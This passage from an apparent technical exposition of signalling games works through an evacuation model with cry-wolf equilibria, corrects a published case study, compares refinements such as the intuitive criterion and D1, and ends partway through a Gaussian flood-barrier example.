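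The first two rows show the officer's difficulty. If she is sincere, occupants obey, which makes her prefer not to be sincere, but occupants ignore her orders if she always gives them.

The general conditions use the officer's threshold under full compliance, k_A = (w_A + c) ÷ [(1 − p)d_A], which is 0.02 in the example.

If k_A lies between γ_n and γ_t and k_F is below γ_t, the officer orders only after a threat signal and the occupant always complies. An order is then worth giving only after a threat signal, and a sincere order is enough to make the occupant leave. Rigos and colleagues call this the ideal situation. The example narrowly misses it because k_A is 0.02 and would have to be above 0.027.

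The authority can always order and the occupant always comply in equilibrium only if k_A is below γ_n and k_F is below π. The occupant learns nothing from the order, so she must be willing to leave on the prior alone. Rigos and colleagues find this outcome rather implausible, because both players would want the building empty in the first place.

There are two reasons the officer might never give an order. An order may cost too much to be worth giving even after a threat signal and with full compliance, which means that k_A is above γ_t. Rigos and colleagues dismiss this possibility too, arguing that nobody would then have set up a way to give orders. Or the officer may expect occupants to ignore her. An order would then cost c and achieve nothing, so she stays silent, and occupants never find out whether they would be right to ignore her. The example has an equilibrium of this second kind,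 in which an occupant who heard an alarm would put the probability of a threat between 0.027 and 0.2. Ruling it out requires further assumptions about how people interpret an unexpected order.

In the remaining case, the officer sometimes gives an order after an all-clear, and occupants sometimes obey. Rigos and colleagues call this the cry wolf effect, after Aesop's fable. It requires that k_A is below γ_n and k_F is between π and γ_t. Wherever there is an equilibrium in which the officer gives orders, the table shows that one.

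| | k_A above γ_t | k_A between γ_n and γ_t | k_A below γ_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| **k_F above γ_t** | No orders | No orders | No orders |
| **k_F between π and γ_t** | No orders | Orders on a threat signal only, full compliance | Cry wolf: excess orders, partial compliance |
| **k_F below π** | No orders | Orders on a threat signal only, full compliance | Orders always, full compliance |

The four cells with orders also have an equilibrium without orders if k_F is above γ_n, because an occupant could then treat an unexpected order as a sign of an all-clear and stay.

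The table leaves out cases in which two quantities are exactly equal. Rigos and colleagues list eleven kinds of equilibrium and set five aside for this reason. If k_F were exactly γ_t, for example, the occupant would be indifferent after a sincere order, and a range of compliance rates would be possible in equilibrium. Slantchev describes a similar case, in which a firm decides whether to build a plant while a rival decides whether to enter the market. That game has infinitely many mixed equilibria only if the rival initially thinks the firm's building costs are equally likely to be high or low. He recommends ignoring such cases, which seems right here too, since no real detector would produce an exact tie.

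### Why both players have to randomise

Suppose the example has an equilibrium in which the officer gives orders. Occupants can't obey every order, because the officer would then give one after either signal, the order would carry no information, and occupants with a belief of 0.1 would stay. They can't ignore every order either, because the officer would stop giving them. So an occupant must obey with some probability strictly between 0 and 1.

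She is willing to do that only if leaving and staying are equally good, which means her belief after an order is exactly 0.2. Neither of the officer's plausible pure plans produces this belief, because sincere orders give 0.308 and constant orders give 0.1. The officer must therefore mix the two, always giving an order after a threat signal and sometimes after an all-clear. The officer is willing to randomise after an all-clear only if an order and silence are then equally good for her, which fixes the compliance rate.

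Slantchev solves a small game by Muhamet Yildiz in the same way. With probability 0.9, the informed player is an ordinary type, who can either take a safe payoff of 4 or let the second player move. If he lets her move, he gets 5 when she plays left and 3 when she plays right. With probability 0.1, he is another type, who always lets her move. She can't tell the types apart. Playing left gives her 2 against either type, while playing right gives her 3 against the ordinary type and −5 against the other.

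If the ordinary type always took the safe payoff of 4, the second player would know that anyone who gave her the move was the other type. She would play left, so the ordinary type could get 5 by giving her the move. If he always gave her the move, she would play right, expecting 2.2, and he would get 3 instead of 4. So he has to randomise. He is willing to do so only if she plays left half the time, which requires her to be indifferent too. She is indifferent only if she assigns probability 1/8 to the other type, and by Bayes' rule the ordinary type must then give her the move with probability 7/9.

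In both games, a player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. Her 1/2 depends on his 3, 4 and 5, and his 7/9 depends on her 2, 3 and −5. Likewise, the officer's rate of unsupported orders depends on what the occupant loses by leaving, and the compliance rate depends on the officer's costs. This feature of mixed equilibria is unintuitive. In this outcome, a change in the occupant's stakes changes the officer's behaviour but not the compliance rate, although one would expect compliance to depend on her stakes.

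The same structure also appears outside fire safety. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), the receiver cooperates if her belief is above a cutoff. In the main equilibrium, ordinary senders send a costly message of reassurance only after an alarming private history, and the receiver's response leaves the sender indifferent between sending the message and not sending it.

These results apply even if nobody randomizes deliberately, as long as an occupant can't predict which all-clears will lead to an alarm, perhaps because the officer is more nervous on some days than on others. The compliance rate can also be the share of a large group that obeys, if each person's danger and costs are separate from everyone else's. A more serious worry is that an indifferent player has no reason to choose the equilibrium probability over any other. An officer who sees an all-clear would do equally well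 by never giving an order, and the figure of 21.9 percent comes only from the requirement that the occupant be indifferent too. The equilibrium figures are best taken as the rates at which neither side has a reason to change its behaviour, and they don't explain how people would reach those rates.

### The example solved

The occupant's indifference gives the officer's plan: an order after every threat signal and after 21.9 percent of all-clears, which comes to 42.2 percent of all occasions. The officer's indifference after an all-clear gives the compliance rate:

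r(0.02703 − 0.01) = 0.01, so r = 0.587.

For general parameters, write q_t and q_n for the probabilities of a threat signal and an all-clear. The same two conditions then give

m_n = (q_t ÷ q_n) × (γ_t − k_F) ÷ (k_F − γ_n) and r = c ÷ [(1 − p)γ_n d_A − w_A].

The occupant's belief after an order is 0.2, so either response is optimal for her. The officer strictly prefers an order after a threat signal, because 0.587 is well above the required 0.034, and is indifferent after an all-clear. Neither player gains by changing strategy, and the beliefs follow from the strategies, so this is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

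Out of 1,000 occasions, the officer gives about 422 orders, 162 of them after an all-clear, and the occupant leaves 248 times. A threat is present on 100 occasions. The occupant escapes harm on about 50 of these and is harmed on the other 50. The losses compare as follows with those in a building with no authority, where the occupant always stays.

| Loss per 1,000 occasions | Officer | Occupant | Either player, with no authority |
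|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from threats | 50.4 | 50.4 | 100 |
| Cost of leaving | 2.5 | 49.6 | 0 |
| Cost of giving orders | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 57.1 | 100 | 100 |

The officer loses 0.057 per occasion and the occupant loses 0.1. The occupant gets no benefit from the detector, the officer or the alarm, because her losses from needless trips down the stairs exactly offset what she gains by escaping half of the threats.

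The occupant's expected loss is π·d_F in every cry-wolf equilibrium, however good the detector is. Because she is indifferent after every order, she would do equally well by ignoring them all, which would put her in the same position as if she never received any.

The officer gains because leaving does her so little harm. Her loss falls from 0.1 to 0.057, and all of the improvement comes from cases where the panel shows a threat. After an all-clear, she is indifferent between giving an order and staying silent, so if the compliance rate stayed the same, she could stop giving unsupported orders and be no worse off.

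The unsupported orders also achieve very little, leading to between two and three extra escapes per 1,000 occasions. The occupant stays at her desk through about 33 of the 80 threats that the detector catches, because she can't tell the orders that follow a threat signal from the rest. Even so, the officer has no reason to stop giving unsupported orders on any given day. The occupant hears only the alarm and responds to what she believes the officer generally does, and staying silent once after an all-clear doesn't change that belief. If occupants came to trust the officer's orders fully, the officer would again gain by giving one after an all-clear.

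### Why the occupant must be unwilling to leave on the prior alone

The cry-wolf outcome requires k_F to be above π. This is because an order can never make the occupant less worried if the officer is at least as likely to give one after a threat signal as after an all-clear.

To prove this, compare how often orders come with and without a threat:

- Pr(order | threat) = τm_t + (1 − τ)m_n
- Pr(order | no threat) = (1 − τ)m_t + τm_n

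Pr(order | threat) minus Pr(order | no threat) is (2τ − 1)(m_t − m_n). Neither factor is negative, because τ is at least 1/2 and m_t is at least m_n, so orders are at least as common when there is a threat as when there isn't. Bayes' rule gives α = π × Pr(order | threat) ÷ Pr(order). Pr(order) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, so it can't exceed the larger one, Pr(order | threat). Hence α is at least π. The two are equal only if the detector is no better than a coin toss (τ = 1/2) or the officer ignores it (m_t = m_n).

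In the cry-wolf outcome, the officer always gives an order after a threat signal and only sometimes after an all-clear, so α is strictly above π. The occupant is indifferent only if α equals k_F, so k_F must also be above π. An occupant who would leave on the prior alone will obey any order, however carelessly the officer gives it, so partial compliance can't occur.

The formula for m_n leads to the same conclusion. When k_F equals π, m_n = 1, so the officer always gives an order. When k_F is below π, the formula gives a probability above 1, so no amount of excess ordering can bring the occupant's belief down to her threshold.

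How common threats are therefore matters a good deal. With the example's costs and an accuracy of 0.8, the prior alone decides which outcome occurs:

| Prior probability of a threat | Outcome, if the officer gives orders in any equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.059 | No orders, because even a threat signal wouldn't persuade the occupant to leave |
| 0.059 to 0.075 | Orders on a threat signal only, full compliance |
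| 0.075 to 0.2 | Cry wolf |
| Above 0.2 | Orders always, full compliance |

Sincere orders with full compliance are possible here only when the probability of a threat falls within a narrow range. Below that range, too many of the detector's alarms are false to convince anyone, and above it, the officer no longer trusts an all-clear enough to stay silent.

The players' thresholds must also be far enough apart that the officer wants an evacuation even after an all-clear, but the occupant does not want one on the prior alone. An all-clear from a detector with an accuracy of 0.8 divides the prior odds of a threat (the probability of a threat divided by the probability of no threat) by 4, so the odds at the occupant's threshold must be more than 4 times the odds at the officer's. In the example they are about 12 times as high. If both players value the harm equally, the condition also means that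 the occupant must lose more by leaving than the officer loses by giving the order and having her leave. This fits the prediction by Rigos and colleagues that there should be no cry wolf effect in an airport terminal, where the authority loses more from an evacuation than a traveller does.

### Checking the published case study

Rigos and colleagues illustrate their results with a case study that fails this test. The prior probability of a threat is 0.0005. With the dollar costs they assume, the worker's threshold k_F is $200 ÷ (0.99 × $1.5 million), or about 0.000135, and the firm's threshold k_A is about 0.000081. They report constant orders with full compliance at an accuracy of 0.7, the cry wolf effect at 0.8, and orders only on a threat signal, with full compliance, at 0.9.

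The middle result can't be right. The worker's threshold is far below the prior, so he would leave on any order. Their formula for the total probability of an order, written with the symbols used here, is

π(1 − π)(2τ − 1) ÷ [k_F·q_n − π(1 − τ)].

For the running example, it gives the correct value, 0.422. For the case study at an accuracy of 0.8, it gives 0.00029985 ÷ 0.0000077, or about 39, which can't be a probability because it is above 1.

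At an accuracy of 0.8, the firm always gives an order and the worker always obeys. For a worker who knows only the prior, leaving avoids an expected harm of 0.0005 × 0.99 × $1.5 million, or about $740, and costs $200. After an all-clear, the probability of a threat is 0.000125, so an order avoids an expected harm of about $186 and costs the firm $120. So neither gains by acting differently. This is the only equilibrium with orders at this accuracy, because the worker leaves after any order, and a firm that expects this gives an order after either signal.

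The slip comes from the list of equilibria that Rigos and colleagues give. For the cry-wolf outcome, they require the follower's threshold to lie between γ_n and γ_t, but the lower limit should be π. Their summary table therefore shows both the cry-wolf outcome and constant ordering for thresholds between γ_n and π, where only constant ordering is possible. The case study's threshold of 0.000135 is in this range, just above γ_n (0.000125) and well below π. These details are from the accepted manuscript. The article was published in *Physica A* in 2019, and Lund University's record of it lists no correction.

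The manuscript also gives two values for the prior, 0.0005 in its table of parameters and 0.1 percent in its text. The result still fails with the larger value, which raises γ_n to 0.00025, so the worker would want to leave even if he could see the all-clear himself.

Changing the detector's accuracy would not produce a cry-wolf outcome either, because neither the prior nor the worker's threshold depends on the detector. At an accuracy of 0.8, changing the prior would not produce one, because the worker's threshold would need to be at least 4 times the firm's, and it is only about 1.7 times as high. A cry-wolf outcome at that accuracy requires different costs.

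The error affects only that range of thresholds. The model is sound, and the formulas for the cry-wolf outcome are correct whenever k_F is between π and γ_t, as it is in the running example. The case study still favours better detection, but for a different reason from the one Rigos and colleagues give. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts evacuations from every occasion to about one in ten, but it doesn't restore compliance, which was already full.

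The $200 is meant to be a worker's daily income, so if an "occasion" is a working day, he takes a risk worth about $750 to earn $200 and would do better to stay at home. The numbers make more sense if an occasion is rarer, such as a day when someone phones in a bomb threat. But then a worker who knew about the call would leave without waiting for an order, which the model doesn't allow.

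## Choosing among equilibria

The evacuation example has two equilibria, the cry-wolf one and a silent one in which the officer never gives an order because the occupant would ignore it. The occupant does equally well in both, but the officer loses 0.057 per occasion in the cry-wolf equilibrium and 0.1 in the silent one.

The silent equilibrium holds only if the occupant would put the probability of a threat at 0.2 or less after an unexpected alarm. Game theorists have devised tests, called refinements, for deciding when such a belief is reasonable.

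### Unexpected alarms as mistakes

Sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson introduced in 1982, keeps the belief between γ_n and γ_t by treating an off-path order as a rare mistake. Suppose the officer hits the alarm by mistake with a tiny probability ε after a threat signal and kε after an all-clear. The ε cancels in Bayes' rule, and the occupant's belief is

α = (0.08 + 0.02k) ÷ (0.26 + 0.74k).

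This is the formula for deliberate orders, with k in place of m_n, so the occupant stays if k is above 0.219. Sequential equilibrium puts no limit on k, so the silent equilibrium satisfies it.

The occupant's belief is plausible if unexpected alarms are accidents. An officer who accidentally leans on the button is equally likely to do so after either signal, so k is 1, the alarm carries no information, and the occupant is right to stay at her desk. A stronger test has to treat the alarm as deliberate.

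### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion (1987) considers which types could have had a reason to take the unexpected action. As Wolitzky sets it out, the test works like this:

1. For each type, find the most it could get from the off-path action, given that the follower's response must be optimal under some belief.
2. If that is less than the type gets in equilibrium, the follower gives the type probability zero.
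3. The equilibrium fails if some type would now gain from the action, even under the least favourable response that the remaining beliefs allow.

The motivation is an imagined speech in which the sender says that she must be one of the types who could gain, since otherwise she would have no reason to act.

In the silent equilibrium, an order that the occupant obeyed would cut the officer's expected loss to 0.02, from 0.308 after a threat signal or 0.027 after an all-clear. Both types of officer could therefore gain from giving the order, so the test excludes neither. The occupant may still hold a belief below 0.2, and the equilibrium passes.

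With a slightly better detector, the intuitive criterion would remove the silent equilibrium. At an accuracy of 0.85, γ_t is 0.386 and γ_n is 0.019. An officer with an all-clear would lose by giving an order even if the occupant obeyed it, so an occupant who receives an order must conclude that the panel showed a threat. She would leave, which makes an order worth giving after a threat signal, and the silent equilibrium fails. The criterion begins to remove the silent equilibrium at an accuracy of about 0.845, where γ_n equals the officer's threshold of 0.02. Sincere orders replace the cry-wolf equilibrium at the same accuracy, so the criterion removes the silent equilibrium exactly when the officer wouldn't want to cry wolf.

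Rigos and colleagues use the intuitive criterion and present their summary table as a list of every equilibrium that passes it, leaving aside exact ties. For costs like those in the example, the table shows only the cry-wolf equilibrium, but it should also show the silent one. The same omission affects the case in which the officer always gives orders and k_F lies between γ_n and π. In their discussion, they call the occupant's belief implausible because the authority would be better off inducing a different one. That may well be right, but it is an argument for using a stronger test than the intuitive criterion.

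### D1

The stronger test that economists use most is D1, which comes from Banks and Sobel (1987) and Cho and Kreps. It compares how easily the off-path action would tempt each type. The follower must give a type probability zero if there is another type that would strictly gain from the action under every response that would make the first type willing to take it.

The responses to compare are compliance rates from 0 to 1, all of which are possible because an occupant whose belief is exactly 0.2 is willing to obey with any probability. An officer with a threat signal gains from an order if compliance exceeds 3.4 percent, whereas an officer with an all-clear needs more than 58.7 percent. Any rate that would tempt the second officer is therefore more than enough to tempt the first, so D1 requires the occupant to attribute an unexpected order to a threat signal. Her belief is then 0.308, which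 is above 0.2, so she leaves. The officer therefore gains by giving the order, and the silent equilibrium fails.

The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The compliance rate that justifies an order falls as the officer's belief in a threat rises, so an officer with a threat signal will always give an order at a lower compliance rate than an officer without one. The silent equilibrium passes D1 only if an order isn't worth giving even after a threat signal, or if the occupant wouldn't leave even knowing that the officer had received one. In all other cases, D1 leaves only the equilibrium with orders. The results that Rigos and colleagues list for these cases are therefore correct under D1, apart from the separate error about when the cry-wolf equilibrium exists.

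D1 does not rule out the cry-wolf equilibrium, because both an order and silence occur in it and Bayes' rule fixes the belief after each. In Spence's model of education, by contrast, D1 selects the separating equilibrium with the least schooling, as Wolitzky explains, because a more productive worker can always set herself apart by studying a little longer. The officer has no such option after a threat signal, because there is only one alarm and it can't be made louder.

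Probability zero may seem too extreme for an officer who could gain even a little. A weaker version of the test, divinity, requires only that an unexpected order not make the less easily tempted type more likely than before. In the example, the belief must therefore be at least 0.1. This still allows beliefs below 0.2, so the silent equilibrium passes.

But the argument against the silent equilibrium needs a much weaker assumption than probability zero. An officer who gives an unexpected order after a threat signal gains 0.288 if the occupant obeys and loses 0.01 otherwise. After an all-clear, she gains 0.007 or loses 0.01. The occupant's belief stays below 0.2 only if the occupant thinks an officer with an all-clear is more than about a fifth as likely to give the order as an officer with a threat signal. That is hard to believe where everyone expects occupants to ignore alarms, because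 an officer with an all-clear benefits from giving the order only if she thinks obedience more likely than not. D1 therefore seems to give the right answer here, unless most unexpected alarms are accidents.

### Is the reasoning consistent?

Wolitzky describes an objection to all such tests, the "Stiglitz critique". It holds that if players can make speeches about how to interpret an unexpected action, the model should include those speeches and the conclusions drawn from them. The example gives this objection some support. Under D1, the occupant is certain that an unexpected order follows a threat signal, and obeys. An officer who foresaw this would also give an order after an all-clear, since full compliance is more than the 58.7 percent she needs, and the occupant would then be wrong to be certain.

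One reply is that D1 only has to show that the players would abandon silence, not what they would do instead. Once orders are a normal occurrence, Bayes' rule, rather than D1, determines the occupant's belief after an order. The only equilibrium with orders is the cry-wolf one, in which that belief is 0.2.

Undefeated equilibrium (Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1993) deals with the problem more directly. *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings* (Jeitschko and Normann, 2009) explains that the test applies only to an off-path action that some type takes in another equilibrium. The follower then interprets the action by considering which types would benefit from it in that equilibrium.

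At an accuracy of 0.85, the other equilibrium is the one with sincere orders, in which only an officer with a threat signal gives orders, and she gains by doing so. The occupant should therefore infer a threat signal from an order, and the silent equilibrium fails. In the main example, the other equilibrium is the cry-wolf one. An officer with a threat signal does better there than under silence by 0.165, but an officer with an all-clear does equally well in both, since she is indifferent to giving an order. This leaves open how often the occupant should expect an order from her. If it is more than 21.9 percent of the time, the occupant may stay, and the silent equilibrium survives.

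### Selection by learning

Another way to defend or correct these tests is to model how people come to play an equilibrium. In Fudenberg and He (2017), *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, newcomers don't know how others behave, so patient senders experiment with different actions. Receivers therefore sometimes see unexpected actions and can learn from experience what they mean.

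In a simple example, a sender is equally likely to be a high or a low type and can enter or stay out. Either type gets a payoff of 0 from staying out. If she enters, a high type gets 2 if the receiver welcomes her and −2 if not, while a low type gets 1 if welcomed and −3 if not. The receiver wants to welcome an entrant if the probability that she is a high type is above 1/3. In one equilibrium, both types stay out because the receiver would take any entrant for a low type. This equilibrium, like the silent one, passes the intuitive criterion but fails D1.

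Suppose the same players meet repeatedly and the senders start out pessimistic. If they care only about the present, they never enter, so they never find out how the receiver would respond. If they are patient, they try entering for a while. The high type's payoff from entering is always 1 higher than the low type's, so she gives up later, if at all. The receiver learns that entrants are at least as likely to be high types as low ones, and welcomes them. For one set of starting beliefs, this happens if senders value a payoff in the next period at 92 percent or more of the same payoff now.

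In general, the more easily tempted type takes the off-path action at least as often as the other, so seeing the action can't make that type less likely. This is enough in the small example because the prior of 1/2 is above 1/3. The silent equilibrium meets this condition because the occupant's prior of 0.1 is below 0.2.

The companion paper by Fudenberg and He (2017), *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, adds the assumption that players know one another's payoffs. It gives a condition that a learning outcome must meet if receivers have strict preferences after every action that occurs. It also gives a stricter condition that, with some further assumptions, guarantees that an equilibrium can arise from learning. The silent equilibrium meets the first condition but fails the second, because an occupant who was sure of a threat signal would leave. These results don't settle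 whether patient officers and occupants could stay in the silent equilibrium.

Clark and Fudenberg (2021), in *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, reach a firmer conclusion by letting the sender add a message to her action, such as "the panel shows a threat". They assume that senders play many more times than receivers, as institutions do when they deal with individuals, and that receivers trust a claim until they have personally seen it proved false. If all types rank the receiver's possible responses in the same way, every stable outcome of learning then passes D1. The officers in the example meet this condition because both types prefer more compliance to less once they have given an order, so the silent equilibrium can't last under these assumptions.

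In the example, most occupants could come to distrust the message only if officers often sent it after an all-clear. Experienced officers would do that only if compliance were at least 58.7 percent, and at that rate an officer with a threat signal would certainly send it too, so there would be no silence.

Which equilibrium survives depends heavily on whether receivers trust messages at first. Clark and Fudenberg give an example in which receivers start out sceptical of every message, and an implausible equilibrium like the silent one survives. In a building, the result would depend on whether new occupants start out trusting the alarm.

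The evacuation game also differs from these models in two ways, with opposite effects. In the models a sender keeps the same type for life, but the officer's type changes with the panel's signal. An officer who wants to find out whether anyone will obey can therefore wait for a threat signal before giving a trial order, which should make trial orders more informative. But receivers in the models learn the sender's type after each meeting, while an occupant learns at most whether there was a fire. Even if the officer gives orders only after threat signals, there is no fire in 69 percent of those cases, so an occupant can't easily tell a lie from a detector error.

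The table shows which beliefs each test allows after an unexpected order in the silent equilibrium, for three versions of the example. The occupant can stay only if the belief is 0.2 or less.

| Test | Better detector (τ = 0.85) | Main example | More frequent threats (π = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with orders | Sincere orders | Cry wolf | Orders always |
| Sequential equilibrium | 0.019 to 0.386: passes | 0.027 to 0.308: passes | 0.097 to 0.632: passes |
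| Intuitive criterion | 0.386: fails | 0.027 to 0.308: passes | 0.097 to 0.632: passes |
| Undefeated equilibrium | 0.386: fails | 0.1 to 0.308: passes | 0.3: fails |
| Learning with known payoffs (Fudenberg and He) | 0.386: fails | 0.1 to 0.308: passes | 0.3 to 0.632: fails |
| D1, and learning with trusted messages | 0.386: fails | 0.308: fails | 0.632: fails |

The cry-wolf case is the hardest because the officer wants the occupant to leave after either signal, but she will leave only if she thinks it fairly likely that the officer saw a threat signal. With the better detector, the officer wants her to leave only after a threat signal, and with more frequent threats, she would leave even if she learned nothing from an order.

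### Noise in how the follower sees the action

A noisy detector makes the officer less certain without making unexpected orders more common. But noise can also enter between the officer's action and what the occupant hears. If alarms sometimes go off by themselves, the occupant will eventually hear one whatever the officer's plan, and Bayes' rule will determine her belief.

Jeitschko and Normann trace this idea to Matthews and Mirman (1983), who studied a monopolist that sets its output to deter a rival. Demand is random, so the price the rival sees depends on both the monopolist's output and chance. Every price is possible under every strategy, so Bayes' rule always determines the rival's belief, and there is often a single equilibrium, in which different types act differently. Carlsson and Dasgupta (1997) used this to select among equilibria. They add noise to an ordinary signalling game,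 let the noise shrink to zero, and keep the equilibrium that remains.

Noise of this kind needn't remove the silent equilibrium, though. Suppose the officer never sounds the alarm, but it has the same small chance of going off by itself whether or not there is a fire. An occupant who hears it knows that it is a malfunction and keeps her prior of 0.1. She stays, so the officer has no reason to sound it. The noise has replaced an arbitrary belief with a correct one, but silence is still an equilibrium.

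Jeitschko and Normann mention a similar case. In a model by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, both types would choose the same action if no one were watching, and any move away from it has a positive marginal cost. Pooling can then remain an equilibrium despite the noise. The officer is in this position, because an order that no one responds to wastes 0.01 after either signal.

The answer changes if fires can set off the alarm, say by heating a wire. If a fire makes a spontaneous alarm more than 2.25 times as likely, the occupant, on hearing the alarm, puts the probability of fire above 0.2 and leaves. The officer can then get her to leave by sounding the alarm, so the silent equilibrium no longer exists.

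Assuming that attention takes effort doesn't rule out the silent equilibrium either. Wolitzky describes work by Denti (2021) in which the receiver must make a small effort to observe the sender's action. This eliminates some implausible equilibria, because a receiver won't make the effort to watch for an action that never happens, so she can't threaten to punish it. But in the silent equilibrium, the occupant's "threat" is to keep sitting at her desk, which requires no attention.

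### Laboratory evidence

Experiments give these tests only qualified support. Rigos and colleagues cite studies that support sequential equilibrium and, once players have had time to learn, the intuitive criterion. Jeitschko and Normann judge the evidence on refinements, starting with Brandts and Holt (1992), to be inconclusive. Even on the more favourable reading, the intuitive criterion may not apply to occupants who have heard very few alarms, because they have had little chance to learn.

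Jeitschko and Normann's experiment compares a game in which the receiver sees the sender's action exactly with one in which she sees it with noise. A worker, who is either suited to a task or not, chooses an effort level between 25 and 65. Suited workers prefer an effort of 50 and unsuited workers prefer 40. A worker loses points equal to half the square of the distance between the chosen effort and the preferred one. A manager sees the effort and decides whether to hire the worker. The worker earns 100 points if hired, and the manager earns 100 points for a correct decision. In the noisy version, the computer adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 to the effort the manager sees.

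The 160 participants played 40 rounds with changing partners and switched roles every five rounds. Depending on the treatment, one third or two thirds of the workers were suited to the task. The table gives the average effort in the last 20 rounds. The predictions for the version without noise rely on refinements.

| Share of suited workers | Noise | Unsuited workers: predicted | Unsuited workers: actual | Suited workers: predicted | Suited workers: actual |
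|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | No | 40.0 | 44.3 | 54.1 | 51.6 |
| 1/3 | Yes | 42.5 | 45.2 | 55.0 | 52.8 |
| 2/3 | No | 50.0 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| 2/3 | Yes | 48.0 | 45.7 | 54.0 | 51.5 |

The treatment most relevant to selection has two thirds suited workers and no noise. Any effort from 50 to 54.1 can then be a pooling equilibrium. The intuitive criterion doesn't rule any of them out, because both types would gain from a lower effort if the manager still hired them. The evacuation example has the same difficulty. Undefeated equilibrium selects 50, and workers chose exactly 50 about 60 percent of the time.

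This is weaker support than it looks, because suited workers prefer 50 anyway. In the first round, before anyone could learn from earlier play, 30 of 44 suited workers across all the treatments chose it. The unsuited workers' choices are better evidence, because about half of them chose 50 although they would have preferred 40. But managers hired only 47 percent of the unsuited workers in this treatment, whereas the equilibrium predicts that they hire everyone.

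Noise had the predicted effect on how far the two types separated. When two thirds of the workers were suited, the gap between the types' average efforts was 5.8 with noise and 4.0 without it. The difference is significant, but it rests on only four independent groups per treatment. With noise, hiring rates were closer to the predictions in all four comparisons, and average efforts were closer in three. Jeitschko and Normann suggest that this is because people make errors anyway, and the noisy model allows for them.

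If they are right, a model in which alarms sometimes malfunction might predict occupants' behaviour better than one in which they never do, even if it is no better at ruling out the silent equilibrium. The experiment couldn't test whether people get stuck in an equilibrium like that one. The workers also knew exactly which type they were, so the only noise was in what the managers saw.

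## Actions that vary in strength

The safety officer can sound the alarm or leave it off, but she can't make it louder when she is more worried. Many authorities have finer control. A firm chooses how much to produce, a central bank chooses an interest rate, and a river agency chooses how high to build a temporary flood barrier.

If the authority can choose any action on a scale, it can reveal its signal exactly, however many values the signal can take. But it can also exaggerate by small amounts. Suppose the river agency wants its barrier to match the height of the water, and also wants residents to expect a high flood so that they carry their furniture upstairs. Residents see the barrier but not the agency's forecast. The agency has a reason to build slightly higher than its forecast warrants, and residents who know this have a reason to discount the barrier's height.

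When the state is a quantity, such as the height of a flood, the models below use each player's average estimate of it. Let t be the authority's estimate after its signal, x its action, and e the follower's estimate after seeing the action. The authority's payoff is V(t, e, x), which already includes the effect of the follower's best response to e.

### Single crossing

Suppose the authority wants the follower's estimate, e, to be high. A strong action can convince the follower only if it is less of a burden for an authority whose own estimate, t, is high. The exact condition, which economists call single crossing, is that the rise in e needed to compensate the authority for a slightly stronger action, x, gets smaller as t rises. If we draw each type's trade-off between x and e as a curve, the curves of any two types then cross only once.

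The officer's alarm has the same property in a simpler form, because she needs less compliance to justify an order after a threat signal than after an all-clear.

Mailath and von Thadden (2010), in *Incentive Compatibility and Differentiability*, point out that the direction in which compensation changes with ability matters. If an extra year of education were easier for less able workers, the compensation would still change steadily with ability, but employers could never use education to tell workers apart.

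### The separating equation

Let X(t) be the action that an authority with estimate t takes in a separating equilibrium. This authority could always pretend that its estimate was some other number s, by taking the action X(s). The follower would believe it, and its payoff would be V(t, s, X(s)). In equilibrium, pretending mustn't pay, so this payoff must be highest at s = t, where its slope with respect to s is zero:

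V_e + X′(t) × V_x = 0, or X′(t) = −V_e ÷ V_x.

V_e is the authority's gain from a slightly higher estimate by the follower, and V_x is the authority's gain from a slightly stronger action, both measured at e = t and x = X(t).

The equation implies that honest authorities must distort their actions. At an authority's ideal action, V_x is zero, so the loss from a tiny exaggeration is almost zero. If exaggerating also raises the follower's estimate, the authority will exaggerate until the loss from going further cancels the gain, which happens some distance beyond its ideal action.

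The derivation assumes that X has a slope, but X isn't known in advance and might jump. Mailath (1987), in *Incentive Compatibility in Signaling Games with a Continuum of Types*, proved that it can't jump under fairly general conditions. An authority at a jump would have to be indifferent between the lower and the higher action, so its ideal would lie between them. Authorities on one side of the jump would then do less than their ideal, and those on the other side would do more. By the equation, the action falls with t for the first group and rises with t for the second, but single crossing doesn't allow the action to change direction.

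Mailath also concluded that single crossing is both necessary and sufficient for a separating strategy of this kind. Mailath and von Thadden later corrected the claim of necessity, since only a weaker version of the condition, which concerns small pretences, is necessary.

### Where the strategy starts

The equation gives the slope of the strategy but not its starting point, so many strategies satisfy it. The lowest possible estimate settles the matter. The follower can't think an authority with that estimate is any lower than it is. If it were doing anything other than its ideal action, it could switch to the ideal one, and the follower's estimate would be at least as high as before. So in any separating equilibrium, this authority doesn't distort its action at all. (If the authority wants the follower's estimate to be low, the same argument applies to the highest type.)

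Economists call the strategy that starts from this boundary condition the least-cost separating outcome, because every other type distorts its action just enough to stop the types just below from imitating it. D1 also selects this outcome in Spence's model.

The necessary distortion can still be large. Mailath and von Thadden solve a model by DeMarzo and Duffie (1999) in which a firm sells part of a security, and only the firm knows the security's expected payoff. If the firm values whatever it keeps at 90 percent of what a fully informed market would pay, everyone would gain if it sold everything. A firm with the least valuable security does sell everything, but a firm whose security is worth 10 percent more sells only (1/1.1)^10, or 39 percent, of it. If it sold more, a firm with the least valuable security would copy it.

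Sometimes no separating strategy exists. In Glosten's (1989) model of share trading, an investor trades partly because of what she knows and partly to reduce her risk. If her information accounts for at least as much of the variation in her trading motives as her wish to reduce risk does, the equation has no solution that covers every possible type. Glosten concluded that too much competition among dealers can harm a market. Mailath and von Thadden object that this conclusion assumes competition leads to full separation.

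### A Gaussian example

The river agency's problem has a complete solution when the state and the error in the agency's signal are normally distributed (Gaussian). Suppose the state is the flood's height in metres relative to the seasonal average, with mean 0 and variance 1. The agency's signal is the state plus an independent error with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the two variances are equal, the agency's best estimate of the state, t, is half its signal. Given that estimate, the state still has a variance of 0.5.

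The agency loses the square of the gap between the barrier and the flood, and gains β for each metre in the residents' estimate. Its expected payoff is

−(x − t)² − 0.5 + βe.

1. Suppose residents expect the agency to exaggerate by a fixed amount D, and subtract it from what they see: e = x − D.
2. The agency then chooses x to maximise −(x − t)² + β(x − D). The slope is −2(x − t) + β, which is zero at x = t + β/2.
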